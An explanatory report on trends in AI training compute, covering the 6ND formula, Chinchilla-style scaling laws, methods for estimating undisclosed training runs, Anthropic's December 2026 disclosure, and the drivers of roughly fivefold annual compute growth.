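# Trends in AI training compute and what continued growth enables

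## What training compute is and why it affects performance

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic that computers perform to train an AI model. For the largest language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a regularly updated set of estimates from the research institute Epoch AI. A model's quality also depends on other things, above all training methods and data. Compute gets special attention because a simple formula relates it to one measure of quality, how accurately a model predicts text, over many orders of magnitude. More compute also helps models do what people want, such as write working software or find security flaws, but how much it helps is much harder to predict.

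### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a word or part of a word. The model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine how it calculates these probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. During training, the model processes a huge body of text in batches. After each batch, the training program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that makes the actual next tokens more probable.

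The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a convenient approximation. To process one token, a model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, and this costs about twice as much as the forward calculation. The total is about 6N FLOP per token, and for a training text of D tokens the compute C is

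C ≈ 6 × N × D

In 2022, the AI company DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. A single Nvidia H800, a chip built for AI work, would take about 19 years to do this much computation at the peak speed used in the cost estimates of *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). Developers therefore run thousands of chips in parallel.

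### Training, research and use

Developers train a model in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict text and code from a very large collection. Further training follows. Today this is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as programming problems and the training program rewards success. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes the later stage as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created, and adds that newer methods can blur the line between the two. A model's training compute includes the compute used in all the stages that produced it. Once the model is in use, its parameters normally stay fixed.

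A trained model also uses compute each time it runs. This test-time compute has become important because recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. By the 2N rule, a model of Chinchilla's size performs about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP to write 10,000 tokens, not counting some extra computation that long texts require. Writing about 420 million answers of that length would take as much compute as training the model.

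Research compute is the compute a developer uses for experiments, rather than for the final training run or for serving users. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI used press reports of figures shown to investors to estimate that the company spent about $5 billion on research and training together, and $1.8 billion on serving users. Only about a tenth of the $5 billion went to the final runs of models that OpenAI released. The rest paid for trial runs, generating artificial training data, and models that were never released. Denain and Wu found that final runs took a comparable share of spending at two smaller Chinese companies, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. The final runs' share of the actual FLOP is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more of the time.

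### Growth rates and logarithmic scales

Researchers nearly always plot training compute on a logarithmic scale because the figures span such a wide range. On this scale, equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP is as long as the step from 10^23 to 10^24. Steady percentage growth appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. On an ordinary scale, if compute grew fivefold a year, only the latest values would be easy to see, because last year's value would be a fifth as high as this year's and the value from the year before a twenty-fifth as high. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses a logarithmic scale to show seventy years of AI systems on one chart, with training compute ranging from about 30,000 FLOP to nearly 10^24.

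Researchers state the same growth in training compute as a yearly multiplier, as orders of magnitude per year, or as a doubling time. If compute multiplies by g each year, it rises by log10(g) orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × log10(2) / log10(g) months. For g = 5, it rises by 0.70 orders of magnitude a year and doubles every 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or 5.2, months.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Growth over five years |
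|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 20.5 months | 0.18 | 8× |
| 2× | 12 months | 0.30 | 32× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 243× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 3,125× |
| 10× | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 100,000× |

The last column shows that five years of fivefold annual growth produces 13 times as much compute as five years of threefold growth, which is why disagreements over the growth rate matter.

### The scaling law

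Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, falls predictably as training compute grows. It measures a pretrained model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token, averaged over all tokens. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token.

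Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each. They then fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from the limited number of training tokens. The constants A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents a and b determine how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

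For Chinchilla, the size term is 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 = 0.08 and the data term is 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 0.16, so the formula gives a loss of 1.94. The table below repeats the calculation for smaller and larger models with the same ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Each row has ten times the parameters and tokens of the row above, and so a hundred times the compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss | Improvement on the row above |
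|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 billion | 14 billion | 5.9 × 10^19 | 2.68 | |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10^21 | 2.18 | 0.50 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 1.94 | 0.25 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10^25 | 1.81 | 0.12 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10^27 | 1.75 | 0.06 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute reduces the loss by about half as much as the one before, so equal improvements require growing multiples of compute. Starting from Chinchilla, reducing the loss by 0.05 takes about 4.5 times the compute. A second reduction of 0.05 multiplies the compute by another 7, and a third by another 16, for a total of more than 500 times the original amount.

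The lower rows may be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the 2022 coefficients fit them badly, partly because of rounding and partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their own fit has a floor of 1.82 instead of 1.69, and exponents of 0.35 and 0.37. That floor is slightly above the 1.81 loss that the original coefficients give for the 700-billion-parameter model. Both fits show diminishing returns, but they imply different limits on how much further the loss can fall.

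### How to divide compute between size and data

Since C is roughly 6ND, a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. They modeled loss as a power law in compute without a floor, in which ten times the compute multiplied the loss by about 0.89, and they estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73. A developer with ten times the compute should then train a model about 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Developers followed this advice, training GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher on some 300 billion tokens each, fewer than two per parameter.

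Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times when compute grows tenfold. They tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data. The formula gives a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher answered 60.0% correctly and Chinchilla 67.6%, so a small difference in loss accompanied a sizeable difference in performance. Chinchilla also takes less compute to run. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only one pair of large models.

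Part of the disagreement came from how the 2020 team measured short training runs. Training programs normally make smaller adjustments towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss. According to Hoffmann and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues planned all runs for the same length and used the loss partway through as the result for a shorter run. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the comparison between model sizes. Pearce and Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), point to another cause. The 2020 parameter count left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into numbers, which holds a large share of the parameters in very small models. When Pearce and Song applied the Chinchilla formula to the small models of the 2020 study and left out the embeddings, they got an exponent close to the old 0.73.

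Small models are also hard to train well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) varied how many combinations of training settings they tried on models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They found no scaling law with 4 or 16 combinations per model size, but an accurate one with 256. A scaling law thus describes what compute achieves when the developer has tuned training carefully, and much research compute goes into that tuning.

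The 2022 result led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter, which Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit supports. Developers now often exceed this ratio on purpose. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the rule minimizes loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model. A company that expects to serve a model to many people can save money by training a smaller one on more than 20 tokens per parameter, because a model with N parameters uses about 2N FLOP for each token it generates.

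### From loss to abilities

Developers can forecast a large model's loss by training much smaller ones. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of GPT-4's final loss based on models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. The company made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from the run, and it was very close to the actual loss.

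Particular abilities have improved less predictably. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues collected cases of abilities that large models have and small ones lack, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' results. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps may come from the scoring. If a test gives credit only for fully correct answers, steady progress doesn't show in the score until it is nearly complete. This explains some cases, but apparently not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues rescored two multiple-choice exams by the probability that models gave to the correct answer, which can improve gradually. Performance still began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain threshold.

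Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them, or 39%, performance improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others it jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or even got worse. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse the ranking of two sets of training data. Models with the same training data and the same loss tend to have the same abilities, so the loss is a useful indicator of ability, but researchers can't use it to tell in advance which ability will appear at which level of loss. OpenAI's Pachocki writes that this relationship was not at all clear beforehand for the company's own models, and that the reasoning that models write out before answering adds greatly to their abilities without lowering the loss.

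For these reasons researchers also measure ability directly. Single tests soon stop being useful. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, and GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023. Companies have since stopped reporting the score, as about 6.5% of the questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining many tests into one score per model. Its method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so models can be compared even if they took different tests. The scale has no natural zero, so it is defined by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (*Frontier Lag*, 2026).

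A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed experts on software and research tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

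## How the compute of a training run is estimated

Developers of the leading models rarely disclose their training compute. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, gave neither the model's size nor the compute used to train it. Most published figures are therefore estimates by outsiders. Analysts typically calculate either how many operations are needed to train a model of a given size on a given amount of text, or how many operations the developer's chips could have performed during the run. Sevilla and colleagues trace both methods to *AI and Compute*, a 2018 analysis by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez.

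### Counting operations

If an analyst knows a model's number of parameters N and number of training tokens D, the formula C ≈ 6 × N × D gives the compute directly. For GPT-3, with its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the result is

6 × (1.75 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^11) = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

The forward pass uses two of the six operations per parameter and token, and the backward pass uses four. The backward pass takes twice as many because the computer does two calculations at each layer. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which the computer needs to correct the layer before it. The other finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters.

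D is the number of tokens the model processes, so text that it processes twice counts twice. The formula omits the work of relating the tokens in a passage to one another, which is usually a small part of the total but grows with the length of the passage.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Such a model contains many separate blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. The other experts do no work on that token, so N must be the number of active parameters, meaning those that a single token uses. DeepSeek reports that its 2024 model V3 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its pretraining compute was therefore about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high.

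### Counting hardware

The other method needs no information about the model:

C ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Suppose a developer uses 20,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100 for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak, and utilization is 40%. The compute is then

20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) = 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP

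Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into the training calculation. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other, and because faults interrupt the run. Some developers also have the chips repeat part of the forward calculation to save memory. Analysts normally leave out this repeated work so the result is comparable with the 6ND count.

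The two methods agree quite well when a developer publishes the inputs, as DeepSeek did for V3. The company reported about 2.66 million chip-hours of pretraining on H800s, which have roughly the same peak speed as H100s. With an assumed utilization of 40%, this gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixth more than the operation count. Matching that count would require a utilization of about 34%.

The estimate also depends on the number format used in training, which is easy to overlook. Chips can store numbers in 16 bits or, less precisely, in 8, and an H100 calculates about twice as fast in the 8-bit format. An 8-bit operation still counts as one FLOP, so an analyst who assumes the wrong format will be off by a factor of about two.

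### Estimating undisclosed runs

For most leading models, analysts have to guess several of these inputs at once, and the errors multiply. In the example above, suppose an analyst knows only that the developer used 15,000 to 30,000 chips for 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% utilization. The lowest combination gives 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest gives 1.6 × 10^26, almost seven times as much. If the chips may have used the 8-bit format, the upper end doubles.

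Leaked details about a training run can narrow the range of estimates. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), leaked data analyzed by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100s for 90 to 100 days. An A100 has a peak speed of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so at 35% utilization the run would have used between 2.1 and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

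Without a leak, analysts can still estimate an upper limit on a training run's compute from the number of chips a company has. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of them. He thought a run of that size was unlikely because OpenAI also needed chips for its users and experiments. The upper limit is itself uncertain. A later Epoch AI analysis acknowledges that it lacks a great estimate of how much compute each of the five best-resourced developers uses.

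The number of chips can be estimated from a data center's electric power. One outside guess put Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a tier above its Opus models, at about 10^27 FLOP. A 300-megawatt data center can run around 200,000 H100s, which would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in three months of 8-bit training at 40% utilization. The weak point is the assumption that Anthropic used so much of its hardware for a single run.

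Training compute can also be estimated from spending. At $2 per chip-hour, $100 million pays for 50 million H100-hours, or 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. The spending figure must include only the cost of the final run. Final runs account for only a small part of a developer's research and training budget, so using the whole budget would overestimate the compute several times over.

Analysts can roughly estimate a model's size from its price and response speed, because a larger model is slower and more expensive to run on the same chips. If they have an estimate of the parameter count N and assume a ratio r of training tokens to parameters, the number of training tokens is D = rN and the training compute is C ≈ 6rN². Because N is squared, an estimate of N that is 50% too high makes the compute estimate 2.25 times too high, even if r is correct.

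Benchmark scores are a weaker guide to training compute. An analyst can plot scores against compute for models whose compute is known, then read off the compute that would match a new model's score. This works only if the new model's developer gets as much performance from each FLOP as the others did. The method can fail badly for a model like OpenAI's o1. An article by Epoch AI and members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter compared o1 with GPT-4o, its probable base model. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, although the extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute.

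Extrapolating from a company's earlier models is also unreliable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to pretrain than GPT-4.5, which was released a few months earlier. Extrapolation would have put GPT-5 at about 10^27 FLOP, because each main GPT model up to GPT-4 used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before.

Epoch AI maintains the best-known database of training compute estimates. Its documentation page, *Estimation*, explains that papers often do not report compute, model size or the amount of data in a straightforward way, so the staff estimate them and record how confident they are. A "confident" entry should be right to within a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" entry to within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" entry to within a factor of 30. If compute grows fivefold a year, an error of a factor of 3 equals about eight months of growth, and an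 error of a factor of 10 about seventeen months.

### What is hard to count

Even a developer with complete records has to decide what counts as a model's training compute. Epoch AI counts pretraining and the training that follows it, but not supporting work such as generating artificial training data. When European legislators drafted the AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of the total, so how the rest was counted hardly affected the result.

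Reinforcement learning makes training compute harder to estimate. A model with N parameters generates attempts at a task, using about 2N FLOP per token, and then learns from them at about 6N per token, for a total of about 8N. Tokens in discarded attempts take only the 2N for generation. Developers rarely publish how many tokens their models generate in this stage, so it is hard to estimate compute by counting operations. Estimating from hardware is also harder, because generating tokens one after another usually leaves more of a chip's capacity idle than pretraining does. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that compute for this kind of training was growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon exceed that of pretraining.

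Distillation makes it harder to decide which compute to count. A small "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to each possible next token. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models this way from a larger one called Behemoth. Training the student takes 6 FLOP per student parameter per token, and running the teacher on the same text takes 2 FLOP per teacher parameter per token. If the teacher has ten times as many parameters, running it takes more than three times as much compute as training the student. Training the teacher takes further compute. Counting only the student's run therefore understates the compute used to produce the student. But one teacher may serve several students, and counting the teacher in full for each would count the same FLOP more than once.

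Developers also use models to write training text, called synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating this text took about 25% of the pretraining compute budget. Phi-4 is an extreme case because an unusually large share of its training data is synthetic. Other models filter or improve existing text, or grade attempts during reinforcement learning. Training and running all of these models takes compute.

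Runs that never lead to a release normally count as research compute, but some are hard to classify. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (2024) cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic finished training a large model, Claude 3.5 Opus, but kept it in-house. The company reportedly used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge that model's answers. If this is right, the Opus run contributed to Sonnet's abilities but is not part of Sonnet's training compute as Epoch AI counts it.

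### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic gave outsiders a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point in a post that day, according to a Chinese news report, ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He added that some of the models used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP and that companies usually keep such figures secret for competitive reasons.

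According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the limit covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. This makes the gap between the estimates and the true values larger than it would be if the limit applied only to pretraining.

In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who had published detailed guesses about Anthropic's models, revised one of those guesses. Nesov had estimated that the initial pretraining of the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is at least three times what the disclosure allows if its "most" includes these models. The table shows the old and new assumptions and the compute calculated from each using 6ND.

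| Nesov's guess for the Opus 4 models | Before the disclosure | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Training tokens | 78 trillion | 27 trillion |
| Number format | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Chips, in H100 equivalents | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Pretraining compute | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP |

No single assumption changed by more than a factor of about two, but together the changes reduce the estimated compute by a factor of four. Hardware counting gives nearly the same result, 7.8 × 10^25 FLOP, for 25,000 H100s running for 90 days in the 16-bit format at 40% utilization. Nesov chose the new assumptions to fit the disclosure, so the new guess doesn't confirm it, but the revision shows how weakly the public evidence had constrained the estimate. Nesov had inferred the model's size partly from Anthropic's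 prices, and could reconcile a much smaller model with the same prices by assuming that Anthropic's chips serve users less efficiently.

An error of a factor of three or four in one estimate would not be unusual, as it is within the margin of Epoch AI's "likely" entries. It matters more that the estimates were typically wrong in the same direction, because a shared bias does not cancel out as random errors largely do when researchers fit a trend to many models. If analysts have overestimated the compute of recent closed models more than that of older ones, they have also overestimated the growth rate. Such a bias could plausibly arise because analysts judge compute partly by performance, so a developer with unusually efficient methods appears to have used more compute than it did.

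Anthropic's disclosure covers only "most" models, so it doesn't establish the compute of any particular one. Nesov thinks the Opus models from 4.5 to 4.8 probably used less than 10^26 FLOP, but the larger Mythos and Fable models may well have used more. Mythos Preview could have used 10^27 FLOP, which would be consistent with everything Anthropic has published. The power-based calculation for that model would give about half as much if the chips used the 16-bit format. Reducing 10^27 by a factor of four, as was done for Opus, would give 2.5 × 10^26, still above 10^26. Nesov has also cut the forecast for Anthropic's next, still larger model by a factor of four, from 6 × 10^27 to 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP.

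The disclosure also does not show that estimates for other companies are too high. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, but acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their data. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. It had projected from the trend that there would be around 30 such models by the start of 2027. Most of the 2026 Claude models cannot be among them. As of December 5, Epoch AI does not appear to have published a response to the disclosure or revised estimates.

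## How fast training compute has grown and what drove it

Training compute for the largest models has grown about four- to fivefold a year since 2010, compared with about 1.5-fold a year in earlier decades. Published estimates of growth since 2010 range from about twofold to more than tenfold a year, mainly because researchers counted different models and started their trend lines in different years.

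### The measured trends

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, which later researchers usually call *AI and Compute*, estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown more than tenfold a year. OpenAI chose 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate, so the trend describes systems near the record for compute. In an addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found a doubling time of about two years before 2012. That roughly matches Moore's law, the observation that transistor density on a chip doubles about every two years.

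Sevilla and colleagues studied 121 models from 1952 to 2022. They found that training compute doubled every 21.3 months before 2010 and every 5.7 months afterwards for what they called regular-scale models. A separate group of very large models began with AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, in late 2015. These models used at least a hundred times as much compute as the others, but their compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

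The evidence for this slower trend is weak. The team chose its 16 models by intuition, justified the choice afterwards with a statistical threshold, and says it is not confident in the distinction. When the team included 19 models in the group, the doubling time became 10.7 months, with an interval extending to 25.6 months. A single trend line fitted to all 98 models since 2010 gives a doubling time of 5.6 months.

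Epoch AI has kept expanding the same dataset and has published several analyses of growth from it, including a detailed comparison using data up to May 2024, a trend for all notable models since 2010, and a regularly updated rate for the largest language models. The table converts all results to growth per year. Epoch AI's intervals are 90% confidence intervals.

| Source | Models counted | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
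|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 well-known, compute-heavy systems | 2012–2018 | 11.5× | none given |
| Sevilla and colleagues | all 19 models | 1952–2010 | 1.5× | 1.3–1.6× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 72 regular-scale models | 2010–2022 | 4.3× | 2.5–6.9× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | 16 large-scale models | 2015–2022 | 2.3× | 1.6–2.9× |
| Epoch AI | notable models | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6× |
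| Epoch AI | ten largest at release | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7× |
| Epoch AI | notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2× |
| Epoch AI | ten largest language models | mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3× |
| Epoch AI | 428 notable models | 2010–September 2025 | 4.7× | 4.3–5.2× |
| Epoch AI | largest language models | since 2020 | 5× | 4–6× |

Epoch AI's headline estimate is that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, while the regression published with it gives 4.7-fold. The difference is well within the uncertainty.

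### Why the rates differ

A model can count as notable if it is highly cited, set a benchmark record, is widely used or matters historically, so the group includes many small models. In 2023 it included both GPT-4, trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and PeptideBERT, a biology model trained with 4.9 × 10^16. Release date explains only about 60% of the variation in compute (measured on a logarithmic scale). Forecasts of the most capable systems need a trend for the largest models, because a trend for notable models describes the field broadly.

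The choice of starting year affects the estimated growth rate most for language models, which were small when the field adopted them. OpenAI's GPT-1 used 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP in 2018, when the largest image models already used several hundred times as much. GPT-3 used 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP two years later, an increase of about 130-fold a year. Part of that growth came from language models catching up with the largest AI models, and it could not continue once they were the largest. Epoch AI finds that growth among the ten largest language models slowed around mid-2020, to about fivefold a year. A trend line that starts in 2017 includes the catch-up period and gives nearly twice that rate.

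One unusual model can also change a trend, as AlphaGo Zero did by making growth look very fast before 2018 and very slow afterwards. OpenAI's 2018 analysis ended with AlphaGo Zero, which OpenAI estimated had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. In 2021 the researcher Alex Lyzhov argued that growth had stalled, because GPT-3 had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero learned by playing Go against itself, and most of its compute went into simulating those games. Epoch AI therefore excluded it and a related model when measuring the growth of the ten largest models after 2018, which raised the measured rate from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

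Epoch AI's more recent list puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's comparison implies. The list gives no reason, but leaving out the compute used for simulated games could explain most of the gap. The lower figure implies that training compute grew 4.2-fold a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, close to the long-run trend.

Growth at the frontier seems to have slowed somewhat around 2018, even excluding the AlphaGo models. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the hardware researchers already had, so they could scale up quickly until they reached about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Tenfold annual growth did not last. If it had continued from AlphaGo Zero, the largest run would have passed 10^30 FLOP by the end of 2024, about two thousand times the largest run known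 today.

Epoch AI also checked its growth rates by extrapolating from GPT-3. Fourfold annual growth gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and 4 × 10^25 by December 2023, when Google released Gemini Ultra. Fivefold growth gives 3 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25. The compute estimates for GPT-4 (2 × 10^25) and Gemini Ultra (5 × 10^25) fall between these projections. This is a weaker test than a real forecast because the researchers already knew these estimates when they chose the rates. Using only data from before GPT-3, they would have had to choose between annual growth of 3.2-fold for notable models and 6.9-fold for the largest ones.

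### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A training run's compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed, their utilization and the length of the run, so its growth is the product of the growth in each factor. AlexNet and GPT-4 illustrate this over a decade. The AlexNet figures come from OpenAI, and the GPT-4 figures come from leaked details of its training run, with an assumed utilization of 35%.

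| | AlexNet (2012) | GPT-4 (2023) | Total increase | Increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2 | 25,000 | 12,500× | 2.47× |
| Length of run | 5.5 days | 95 days | 17× | 1.31× |
| Peak speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 1.58 × 10^12 | 3.12 × 10^14 | 197× | 1.66× |
| Utilization | 33% | 35% | 1.06× | 1.01× |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10^17 | 2.2 × 10^25 | 45 million× | 5.4× |

The yearly factors multiply to 5.4. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for a little over half of the growth, faster chips for 30% and longer training for 16%. Some of the speed gain came from less precise number formats. Two models can't establish a trend, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also finds that the number of chips was probably the largest driver among frontier models since 2018.

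Using more chips took engineering as well as money. According to OpenAI, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight chips, because few researchers had the infrastructure to train on many. From 2014 to 2016, large experiments used 10 to 100. The usual method split each batch of examples among the chips, but beyond a certain batch size, extra examples improved the model less and less, which limited how many chips were useful. Faster connections between chips and training methods that worked with much larger batches then raised this limit.

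The length of the training run is the best-measured factor for recent models. Epoch AI finds that it has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 (90% interval 1.3 to 1.5), based on 38 language models that were among the five largest at release. If total compute grew fivefold a year, the combined speed of the chips must have grown about 3.6-fold a year (5 / 1.4). If individual chips became 1.35 to 1.7 times as fast each year, the number of chips per run grew 2.1- to 2.6-fold a year.

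Epoch AI also says that longer training contributed about a third of all scaling since 2018, which doesn't fit well with these rates. If training compute grows fivefold a year and run length grows 1.4-fold, longer runs account for about a fifth of the growth on a log scale. To account for a third, runs would have to lengthen about 1.7-fold a year. Run length may have grown faster before 2020, or the two figures may come from different sets of models. Longer training will probably contribute less in future, because runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense.

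### The cost of a run

Training costs have risen about 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Compute equals the money spent multiplied by the computation each dollar buys, so this figure provides a second check on the growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year since 2023, and an earlier analysis put the rate at 1.35-fold. Multiplying these rates by 3.5 gives compute growth of 5.2-fold or 4.7-fold a year, both close to the measured fivefold. Higher spending thus accounts for nearly four-fifths of the growth, and cheaper computation for the rest.

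On average, buyers of AI chips got almost no more performance per dollar in mid-2024 than in early 2023. Performance per dollar then roughly doubled as Blackwell, a newer generation of Nvidia chips, came to make up most new spending.

Costs that rise 3.5-fold a year grow more than 500-fold in five years. In 2018 OpenAI thought the largest training runs used hardware that cost a few million dollars to buy, and that each run's share of that cost was much lower. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would cost about $700 million, or about half that if it used the faster 8-bit format.

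### Whether the trend held in 2025 and 2026

The largest known amount of compute used to train a model kept rising until mid-2025. On Epoch AI's list, the record at the end of 2023 was Gemini Ultra's 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP. xAI's Grok 3 reached 3.5 × 10^26 in February 2025, and Grok 4 reached 5.0 × 10^26 that July. Extrapolating from GPT-3 to July 2025 gives 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP at fourfold annual growth and 1.2 × 10^27 at fivefold, so Grok 4 is within the trend's range but near the low end.

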